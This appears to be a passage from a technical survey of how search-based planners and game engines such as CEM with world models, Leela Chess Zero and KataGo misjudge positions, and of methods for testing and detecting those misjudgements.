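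With σ = 0.1, the formula gives upper bounds of about 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for the 9,000 that CEM evaluates. A more exact expansion in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives about 0.26 and 0.38 for independent errors. Going from 100 candidates to 9,000 therefore adds much less overrating than doubling σ would, so searching where the model is inaccurate is a greater risk than searching many candidates.

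The bound holds even when errors are correlated, but the overrating only grows at this rate if they are independent or nearly so. An error that all the plans share changes every score equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows that when every pair of errors is equally correlated, only the unshared part grows with N. In the Metaworld demonstrations, about half of the squared prediction error was common to all the plans for a task. If the same were true of the 9,000 candidates, the bound would fall from 0.43 to 0.30. For the overrating to grow at this rate, the plans must also be about equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

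CEM breaks the assumptions in two ways that have opposite effects. It draws each round near the previous top-scoring plans, so many candidates share nearly the same error, and 9,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent draws. But those plans scored well partly because of their errors, so the search also moves towards regions where the model overestimates plans. In RoboCasa, the errors were larger for plans that differed more from any demonstration, so σ can also grow during the search. The formula doesn't show which effect is stronger.

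The Metaworld data show the effect of selection directly. In the median case, the demonstration most similar to the task, which was not chosen for its low cost, turned out 0.23 better than predicted. The lowest-cost of 100 demonstrations turned out 0.14 better, and CEM's lowest-cost candidate turned out 0.29 worse.

The same thing happened when the candidates were fixed in advance, as the derivation assumes. DINO-WM solved 45% of the new Metaworld tasks with one demonstration to choose from, 54% with five, and only 50% with thirty, even though the thirty included at least one working plan for 95% of the tasks.

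Pham and Bera point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) that a low average prediction error gives little protection, because the optimizer concentrates on errors that are rare in the data. But a more powerful optimizer doesn't always make this worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task. With ten-step plans, every planner overestimated its reward by 2.05 to 2.19, and the new gradient-based planners were no more optimistic than those that sampled at random. Much of that optimism came from a value function that the designers had deliberately fitted to be optimistic.

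### Working plans that the search gives up

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's plan after every round instead of only at the end. On Wall with DINO-WM, 56% of the plans worked after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. CEM's final plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. The predicted cost barely distinguished the plans that still worked from those that had stopped working, with an AUROC of 0.51.

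This seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues, who labelled most Wall failures as search failures. The two groups used different settings, but both labels could apply even to the same failure. This would happen if the known path through the door had the lowest cost, CEM's final plan a higher one, and a working plan from an earlier round the highest. Because the planner never tried the known path, this would count as a search failure under the rule. But the planner would also have replaced a working plan with a bad one that scored better, which is a misjudgment. Jia and colleagues saved only the last round of candidates on Wall, so their comparison could not have included the earlier plan. On PushT the two studies agree, since Tian and colleagues found that CEM with DINO-WM never ended with a failing plan after finding a working one.

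Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

On Wall, they traced the errors to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action would change the position, so the search settled on actions that were too large. The model's validation loss was normal, presumably because the validation data contained the same mistake. Training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

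Tian and colleagues also found a repair that doesn't require knowing about the mistake. A small second network estimates the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that total. This raised success on Wall to 76%. It brought no significant gain for the planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%.

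Better data can't remove every error of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, for large sets of policies, every model has such a pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a planner will find the pair, or how harmful the mistake will be.

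A second theorem in the paper limits the cost for short plans. Let ε be the largest ranking mistake that the designer will accept, in units of the maximum reward per step, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. Larger mistakes are impossible if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps it takes into account, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

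With ε = 1 and a prediction error of 1%, the horizon H is 11 steps. Cutting the error tenfold, to 0.1%, only triples the horizon, to about 33 steps.

### Planning for the model to be wrong

Pessimistic planning lowers the score of any plan that relies on uncertain predictions. *WOMBET* (2026) trains several models on the same task and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. This score is a lower bound on the plan's true return if the disagreement is always at least as large as the models' error. That condition fails when all the models make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on Wall with five predictors, and success rose from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for their own check. The mislabelled positions may explain the gap, since predictors that learn from the same wrong labels would tend to agree on wrong answers.

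Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, developed a pessimistic version of MCTS. Whenever it backs up a value, it uses the worst case among all models within a chosen distance of the simulator. They proved that its estimates converge as fast as those of ordinary MCTS. It also performed better when the simulator was wrong in two small test problems, a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake. The designer still has to choose the distance, and the guarantee covers only simulator errors within that distance.

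Another approach is to keep the search close to behaviour that already works. *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidates around the actions of an existing policy, which reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge plans from elsewhere and make short corrections to them. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding on Metaworld that starting CEM from demonstrations raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88 of 112, even though every failure there had been a scoring failure.

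A designer can also check a model before relying on it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) certifies a world model for planning only if, after allowing for the model's estimated error, no single fixed action would beat the planner by more than a set margin. A fixed action can do nearly as well as a planner. In RoboCasa, a robot that kept still solved 69 of 90 tasks, while CEM with DINO-WM solved 75.

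When the model is wrong about the physics, it needs new data. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted a cube would attach to the robot's arm even when the gripper had missed it. The researchers let the planner act on such predictions, trained the model on the resulting failures and then retrained the planner. With one of the two models they tested, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. They could not say when the planner would start exploiting the model's errors again.

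## How can wrong evaluations be found by testing?

Jia and colleagues could diagnose a robot's failures because they already had a working plan. Testing a game program's evaluations is also easiest when someone knows the right answers. In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the true value of every position and compare it with the program's evaluation.

### Games that a computer can solve

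In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on tic-tac-toe with 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and on Connect Four. On the 3-by-3 board, the programs soon played perfectly when they searched. But when the researchers checked the value network in every legal position, it was often wrong, and it sometimes rated a won position as an almost certain loss. The errors were largest in positions the programs had rarely or never visited in training.

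In some of these positions, the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Training fits the two outputs to separate targets and doesn't require them to agree. Match results don't expose the contradiction, because search can find the right move anyway.

The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the prediction and the true result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The largest possible error is therefore 4, and any error above 1 means the network favoured the wrong player.

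To test for bad evaluations in the two larger games, a trained program played 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its own search rated lowest. This led it into positions that it had explored little in training. In 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, the test found more than 10,000 endgame positions with an error above 1 for each of three separately trained programs. In Connect Four, it found more than 50,000. The average error was 2.63 in the first game and 2.36 in the second. A network that gave a player with a certain win only a 19% chance of winning would have an error of 2.63.

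Grupen and colleagues then changed the training in two ways and called the result VISA-VIS. The program sometimes chose its training moves with the value network instead of the search, so that bad values affected its play. Along with each position, it also stored the rotation, reflection or colour swap whose evaluation differed most from the original's. On the positions collected earlier, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

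That is a large improvement, but an error of 1.20 still puts a won position slightly on the losing side. The comparison also favours VISA-VIS, since the researchers had picked those positions because the standard program misjudged them. The complete check on ordinary tic-tac-toe is fairer, and in it VISA-VIS made errors above 3 in 0.6% of positions, about a seventh of the standard program's rate.

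They also measured how far the policy and value networks disagreed. They turned the values into a second policy, which gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the position it leads to. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies fell from 1.41 to 0.327 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe. But a divergence doesn't always indicate an error. Since v lies between −1 and 1, the second policy can make a winning move at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as a losing one. With one winning move and five losing ones, a program that is certain of the right move and has perfect values still gets a divergence of 0.52. This may be why a program trained from random starting positions had a high divergence even though it made almost no large value errors.

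### A simple rule that self-play struggles to learn

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short rule gives the true value of any position. The player to move is losing if the heap sizes, added in binary without carrying, give a "nim-sum" of 0, and is winning otherwise. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the two 5s cancel and the 1 and 3 give 2, so the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2.

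In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, and counted how often the value network favoured the right player. The last column below comes from applying the nim-sum rule to every position, not from their paper.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90.0% |
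| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare these results with guessing, which would be right half the time. But a network that classified every position as won would score 90% with five heaps, as high as the trained network. With six or seven heaps it would do far better than the trained network, assuming the 10,000 positions they sampled were typical. The 90% is therefore poor evidence that the trained network learned the rule, although individual examples show that it could distinguish some won positions from lost ones.

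With seven heaps, the network's values for moves from the starting position were close to zero, which is uninformative but not overconfident. The network more clearly misjudged a position with six heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. Taking nine loses, but the network gave that move an 81% chance of winning. Search eventually corrected the choice, with the winning move receiving 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after about 4.2 million.

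Search did not help in the five-heap position described above. The policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses. The winning move is to take seven, but it had received only 0.00021% of the visits after 4.2 million simulations. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the policy network's overconfidence. But their reported visit shares imply that the search visited the winning move once in the first 64 simulations, had not visited it again by 65,536, and had visited it about nine times by the end. Since the search tried the move early and then did not return to it for so long, the value network probably misjudged the resulting position too.

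Answer keys can also contain mistakes. Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine as a winning move from the seven-heap starting position. Under the nim-sum rule, that move loses, and the winning move in that heap is to take three.

They suspected that neural networks have trouble learning the nim-sum, because changing a single counter can reverse the result. To test this, they replaced the networks with lookup tables and trained again on five heaps. The tables chose correct moves about twice as often as the policy network, but their values were about as accurate as the value network's. So the networks' trouble with the nim-sum explains the bad moves better than the bad evaluations. In a second test, each player could take only from certain heaps, so the nim-sum no longer mattered, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

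Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in every position that can arise. A champion can steer the game towards positions it knows, so match results measure only the first kind of skill.

### Chess and Go endings with known answers

Nobody has solved chess, but computers have solved every ending with up to seven pieces and stored the results in a database called a tablebase. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the method, retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games. It applies the minimax rule to one position after another, and any position it never marks as won or lost is a draw.

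Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all positions with three or four pieces in which a player could make a mistake. They counted a mistake when the chosen move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 simulations per move, Leela's strong network made no mistakes with three pieces. These are its results with four, where each side has a king and one other piece:

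| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, Leela made one mistake in about 430 positions without search and one in about 29,000 with it. These rates are very low, but they count wrong moves rather than wrong evaluations. A program can badly misjudge a position and still play correctly, as the tic-tac-toe programs did.

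The value network clearly caused a few of the remaining mistakes. In one position, two king moves win and a third draws. The value network gave the drawing move 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39. Leela chose the drawing move until its search reached about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the policy network ranked the winning move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move because of the value network's evaluations. A short search can therefore make a decision worse if the evaluations it relies on are wrong.

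The errors also fit the idea that programs misjudge rare positions. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions are draws. Without search, the strong network went wrong in 2% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. This evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues did not check how often such positions came up in training.

Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the tests to five pieces. Husna and Müller (2025), summarizing the thesis in *Analysing KataGo*, write that some of those endings were far too hard for the best available network, even with deep search. They also describe an earlier test on the board game Awari, in which two leading programs that people had assumed to be nearly perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

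Husna and Müller ran a similar test on KataGo. They used Go puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the remaining fights don't affect each other, so an exact solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results. On 22 hard puzzles that White can win by half a point, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As they kept doubling the number of visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

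In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimated chance of winning stayed high even for the losing moves, so more search gave it little basis for choosing. In another, it estimated the chance of winning at below 40% for every move, although one of them wins, and more than 200,000 visits did not change that. These puzzles are unusually demanding because they are decided by half a point, a very small margin in Go. When KataGo played against the solver from easier winning positions, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

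### Comparing a program's answers with each other

Most chess and Go positions have no known answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, test such positions by asking a program about several related ones. The tester needs two relations: P, which holds between the positions, and Q, which must then hold between their true values. The program f is consistent if, whenever P holds,

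P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If P holds and the evaluations violate Q, at least one evaluation is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing.

In the simplest case, the two positions have the same true value v. Then the errors in their evaluations, |f(x₁) − v| and |f(x₂) − v|, add up to at least |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|. If the two evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more.

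Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero:

- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation. Leela scores each position for the player to move, so the sign should flip but the size should stay the same.
- Board symmetries. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the result.
- Mirroring. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move gives an equivalent position, even with pawns.
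- Recommended moves. Playing the program's own best move should leave the evaluation roughly the same.

The last check allows for some change in the evaluation, since the game is slightly closer to its end. Leela evaluated each position with 400 search nodes, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. For the symmetry check, the researchers generated random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation over seven rotations and reflections. The other three checks used middlegame positions from master-level games.

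| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela is usually consistent, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one of the recommended-move failures, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could force checkmate. A chess novice could see that the two estimates conflict without knowing which was right.

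Leela passed the mirroring check most often, probably because it represents each position from the point of view of the player to move, so its network receives almost the same input for both boards. If so, the result reflects the input format more than Leela's chess judgment.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the number of recommended-move failures by a factor of 3 for differences above 0.05 and 6.6 for differences above 0.25. Even if the faster rate continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take about 160 times as much search.

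Random testing also misses many failures that a directed search can find. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those with the largest differences, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. With 50,000 positions and 1,600 nodes each, its first run found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as random sampling. The random sample had only about five such cases, so the factor of nine is very rough. Many of the cases the algorithm found may also be variants of one another, since it makes new positions from old ones.

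Stockfish also sometimes failed each of the four checks. It showed large differences more often than Leela, but the two engines' scores aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish can report a 100% chance of winning without having found a checkmate. Fluri and colleagues also compared two versions of Stockfish, one with a handwritten evaluation function and one with a neural network. The handwritten version was more consistent when it searched far more positions to match the other's playing strength, but about as consistent or less so when both searched the same amount. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

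The symmetry check used randomly generated boards, so its failure rates don't show how often an engine contradicts itself in real games. The failures can still reveal weaknesses that an opponent could look for.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies similar checks to language models. It also measures their accuracy by comparing them with Stockfish, usually at a search depth of 10 plies. This method is practical, but it counts a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from Stockfish's, even in a fortress that Stockfish misjudges.

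### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

Go has fewer exact symmetries that change the position in an interesting way. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead used approximate equivalence. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones inside areas a player already controlled, where extra stones should make almost no difference.

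KataGo with 800 simulations served as the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The examiner was also given the best move from the original position as a hint, in case the extra stones had misled it too. An attack on the evaluation succeeded if the program being tested roughly agreed with the examiner before the change and differed from it by at least 50 percentage points afterwards. An attack on the move succeeded if the program switched from a good move to one that lowered the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

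They tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one successful attack using up to two stones.

| Simulations per move | Wrong evaluation | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

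These percentages can't be compared directly with Leela's 0.09%, because they count every game with at least one failure, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. The tests also stopped at 50 simulations, far below the 4,096 visits at which KataGo still lost to the ring attack, so they don't show how often such stones would mislead it with more search.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and came to the same conclusion about the rest after more thought. They could recognise all the wrong moves as mistakes when the network played without search, but 70% when it played with search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

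The altered positions also have an unrealistic history. The programs receive the latest moves as part of their input, and a competent player would hardly ever make the moves used here. A program might therefore fail because of the strange history rather than the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues found evidence for this. In one example, KataGo overlooked a move that would have captured a large white group, but its network found the move when the history ended with a relevant white move instead.

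Averaging the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same history made attacks on its move less successful. On the 19 games, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. So the history accounts for some of the failures, but probably not most.

The final judge in this method can be weaker than the program being tested if the test produces errors that are easy to verify. In NoGo, a game in which capturing is forbidden, Lan and colleagues checked mistakes with a traditional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network being tested. It still confirmed serious mistakes by the network in 10 of 20 games.

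### Errors that pass the checks

A consistency check can show that an evaluation is wrong but not that it is right. In the drawn fortress game against Leela, Stockfish's estimate stayed above 99% for so long that it would have repeatedly passed the recommended-move check.

Symmetry checks are also least useful against the most systematic errors. Suppose a program misjudges each of a position's eight rotations and reflections with probability q, independently and by the same amount. The check finds a difference unless all eight evaluations are right or all eight are wrong, so its chance of detecting the error is

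1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

With q = 0.5, this is 99%. With q = 0.9 it falls to 57%, and with q = 0.99 to 8%. If the program always misjudges the position, the check never detects the error. The independence assumption is unrealistic, but even without it the checks should be good at finding unstable errors and poor at finding stable ones, including the most complete blind spots.

A deeper search has a similar weakness as a judge. Lan and colleagues' examiner used KataGo's own network, so a position that both the examiner and the program misjudged would not count as a failure. KataGo misjudged rings even with thousands of visits, so an examiner with 800 simulations would probably have missed those errors.

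A better-chosen metamorphic relation can detect wrong evaluations of rings. Wang and colleagues compared a closed ring with a broken one, a metamorphic test that needs no stronger program to check the result. But they knew to compare those two boards only because their trained attacker had already exposed the weakness.

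## What warning signs appear while the agent is deciding?

A tester can compare evaluations with solved endings, or break a ring of stones and see whether the estimate changes, but an agent in the middle of a game has only what its own networks and search produce. KataGo's analysis engine can report the network's estimate without search, the estimate after search, each move's prior and visits, and a forecast of how uncertain the estimate is. Any of these could serve as a warning sign, but most of them come from the same network that makes the mistake.

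### A falling or swinging estimate

The check that needs the least computation compares the agent's current estimate of its winning chances with earlier ones, but it tends to warn late. AlphaGo's estimate did not fall sharply until eight moves after its mistake in game 4, and KataGo's often collapsed just one move before the capture. In the fortress that Stockfish misjudged, the estimate stayed close to certainty, so this check would have missed the error.

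Repeated swings are better evidence. Suppose an agent's estimates are calibrated at every move, and let L be its estimated chance of losing. The average of L's later values then equals its present value. If L later reaches some level m with probability p, that average is at least p × m, so p can be at most L/m. When an agent estimates a 99% chance of winning, L is 0.01, so its estimate should fall to 50% in at most 2% of cases and to 1% in at most about 1%. A rise from 1% back to 99% should also happen in at most about 1% of cases.

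In the ko fight described earlier, from a game that Wang and colleagues selected at random, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% to below 1%, then crossed almost the whole scale four more times. If the estimates were calibrated, the probability of these swings would be at most 0.09/0.99 × (0.01/0.99)⁴, or about one in a billion, so they can't have been calibrated for that game. The first fall came 23 moves before the capture, much earlier than usual.

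An alarm based on swings in the estimate still wouldn't show which estimate was right, and only some of the lost games had swings. Someone would also have to measure how often swings occur in ordinary ko fights, because no real program is perfectly calibrated.

### When the search disagrees with the network

A program can also compare the network's first estimate of a position with what the search finds below it:

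gap = network's estimate − average value of the moves searched, weighted by visits

In the invented game tree, the gap after move A was zero until the search tried the refutation Y. The gap was 0.006 after one visit to Y and 0.17 after 38 visits.

KataGo already uses such gaps to correct its evaluations during a search. According to its documentation, the program groups positions mainly by the last two moves and the pattern of stones around the latest one. It then averages the gap in each group and subtracts 35% of that average from the network's estimates in the group. This made KataGo 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, so the gaps must reflect real errors in ordinary positions.

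*ATPO* (2026), a method for training medical dialogue systems, uses a similar gap to decide where to search more. It takes the difference between a state's estimated value and the average value one step later, and combines it with the spread among the possible actions.

These gaps can't reveal a move that the search hasn't tried. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which the correct move had priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%, respectively. With the constants used earlier for the move that rescues a ring, the search wouldn't try the 0.008% move until about 2.8 million visits.

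The gap between the two estimates also stays small when the network makes the same error throughout the tree, as KataGo's does until the search gets close to the capture. When the gap is large, both estimates can still be wrong, as AlphaZero's were on the original Penrose position.

### When the policy disagrees with the value

Another check uses the value network to evaluate the position after every legal move, then compares the best-rated move with the move the policy network rates highest. This kind of check can expose mismatches like those in the tic-tac-toe programs that Grupen and colleagues trained, which sometimes chose a winning move while predicting a loss.

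Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide the best figure for a strong program in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela Chess Zero's network favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. In 97.0% of them, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move its policy preferred.

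That 97% is a detection rate on known mistakes. It doesn't measure how often the two outputs disagree when the policy is right, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%, which probably favours positions that the value output judges well.

The signal works best when the policy is wrong and the value network is right. In KataGo's ring games, the policy neglected the threatened group, and the value network also wrongly rated the position as won. A value network that rates nearly every move at 99% gives little reason to question the policy's choice.

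### Asking several networks

A designer can train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *UC-Search* (2026), which plans control actions with delayed effects, measures this disagreement by the variance of the networks' predictions. It adds up this uncertainty along each path and lowers the score of actions with uncertain predictions.

The variance leaves out any error that the networks share. If network j's error is s + uⱼ, where s is common to all the networks and uⱼ is specific to network j, subtracting the average prediction removes s, so the variance depends only on the uⱼ. If five networks rate a lost ring at 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, each is wrong by almost 1, but their standard deviation is 0.008.

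The documented cases suggest that s is often large. Ring attacks worked on Go programs from several teams, and all ten of Zahavy and colleagues' chess players failed on almost half of the Penrose set. But a penalty for disagreement helped on the navigation task Wall.

An older version of the same network may not offer a more independent opinion, even if it withstands an attack that beats newer versions. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that beat an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones, and that the final attack worked poorly against the early version. But the early version may have survived the final attack by defending needlessly rather than by judging the threatened group any better.

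### A network that predicts its own error

KataGo's network also has an output trained to predict its own short-term error. One output predicts an average of the search's evaluations over the coming moves:

target = (1 − λ) × (V₀ + λV₁ + λ²V₂ + …), with λ ≈ 5/6

One output of KataGo's network predicts Vₖ, the search's evaluation k moves later. Another output predicts the squared error of that prediction. KataGo then gives less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error.

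This and a change to how widely the program explores made KataGo about 50 Elo points stronger than the previous release at its best exploration setting. According to the documentation, manual inspection showed that the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises during fights and falls again once they are settled. The documentation gives no detection rate for positions that KataGo misjudges.

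Because the target comes from later searches and not from the result of the game, the output measures how much the estimate is likely to change soon. Suppose KataGo's estimate stays at 0.99 for k more moves and then drops to 0. The target is 0.99 × (1 − λᵏ), so the true short-term error is 0.99 × λᵏ:

| Moves until the estimate collapses | Short-term error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.026 |
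| 40 | 0.0007 |

Even a perfect prediction of short-term error would therefore give little warning 20 moves ahead. KataGo's prediction is unlikely to be that good on rings, because its training games contained so few of them. In a fortress, the estimate might never collapse, so the correct short-term error would stay close to zero.

### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended MCTS to track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and not from chance events. Each new position in the tree gets a value and a variance, and the search backs up both. For one simulation, the variance is

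Var(return) = Σ γ²ʲ × Var(rewardⱼ) + γ²ᵀ × Var(final value)

Here γ discounts later rewards, and T is the number of steps before the search stops. The formula assumes that the errors in the rewards and the final value are independent. In Go, the rules determine the result exactly, so only the value network's variance remains.

The search then has to combine many simulations. If 1,000 evaluations each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and independent errors, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.006. If they all share one error, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.2. Because all the evaluations come from the same network, Oren and colleagues average the standard deviations. This gives the more cautious answer and keeps more search from making a shared error look smaller.

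To explore, the new method adds β standard deviations to a move's value so that the search favours uncertain moves. In one test, the agent had to write short programs in a language with a single instruction and got a reward only for a correct program. In another, it had to find a reward at the end of one particular path through a grid. The new method learned much faster than ordinary AlphaZero on the harder programming task, and solved grids that AlphaZero could not solve in reasonable time.

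A negative β would make the agent cautious, as Oren and colleagues suggest, but they tested only exploration. Their theoretical guarantee for exploration would also be hard to use as a safety margin. At 95% confidence, it requires a margin of 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a margin of 0.9, almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also assumes unbiased estimates, but estimates in a blind spot are biased.

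*PlanU* (2025) stores a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, and combines it with the novelty of each state to guide the search. The range helps when the same action can lead to different outcomes, but it will be too high if all the recorded returns are too high. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that existing uncertainty estimates for reinforcement learning work in practice but lack sound theory and convergence guarantees.

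### Distance from the training data

Oren and colleagues also measure novelty, because the uncertainty estimate itself may fail in unfamiliar positions. They do this either by counting visits or with random network distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on positions from training. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar positions, so the size of its error is used to measure novelty.

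In the small games that Grupen and colleagues checked, the largest errors occurred in positions that training had rarely or never reached. A measure of novelty would probably also have flagged the scattered stones that made KataGo pass too early. But most Go positions are new in some way, so a useful measure has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

That choice made a large difference in the programming experiment. The version of the agent that counted only the inputs and outputs before and after running the program found a correct program much earlier than the version that counted complete program states.

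Rings are hard for any measure of distance between boards. A single stone can close or break a ring, so a distance based on stones would treat the boards with and without the complete ring as almost identical. A distance based on the network's internal activity might separate them better.

### Activity inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues compared that internal activity on pairs of nearly identical boards, without search. Layer 26 of KataGo's network contains 256 channels, each a map with one number for every point on the board. When the researchers closed or broke a ring, two or three of these channels changed across the whole board, especially those labelled M4 and K15.

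| Position | Change between the two boards | Threatened group | Change in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones change colour | Lost | Strong |
| From a game against one of the researchers | One stone changes colour | Lost | Strong |
| Based on a game against the attacker | One stone moves one point | Safe | Weaker |
| Control from the same game | One stone moves, but the ring is already broken on both boards | No ring | Nothing unusual |

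The control makes it unlikely that M4 and K15 respond to just any small change on the board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later version trained on rings, using the same ring position for both.

Nine versions of the network, two of which had trained on rings, differed little up to about layer 11. The differences became pronounced from around layer 21, mainly in the version with the most ring training. Because these pronounced differences begin before layer 26, M4 and K15 may reflect the mistake without causing it.

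These channels may help explain the error, but they aren't a working detector. Wang and colleagues identified them by examining a handful of positions. They set no threshold for an alarm and did not measure how often the channels react in ordinary games. The channels also responded to the safe ring, in a position KataGo really was winning, so they seem to indicate rings more than errors. Another network may represent rings in different channels.

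A short program can find a ring without using activations, by checking the board for a closed group that separates the stones inside it from those outside. Activation analysis would add more if it exposed a weakness nobody had thought of, but here the researchers already needed to know about rings to build the pairs.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network's internal activity can also contain information about future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without MCTS. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not.

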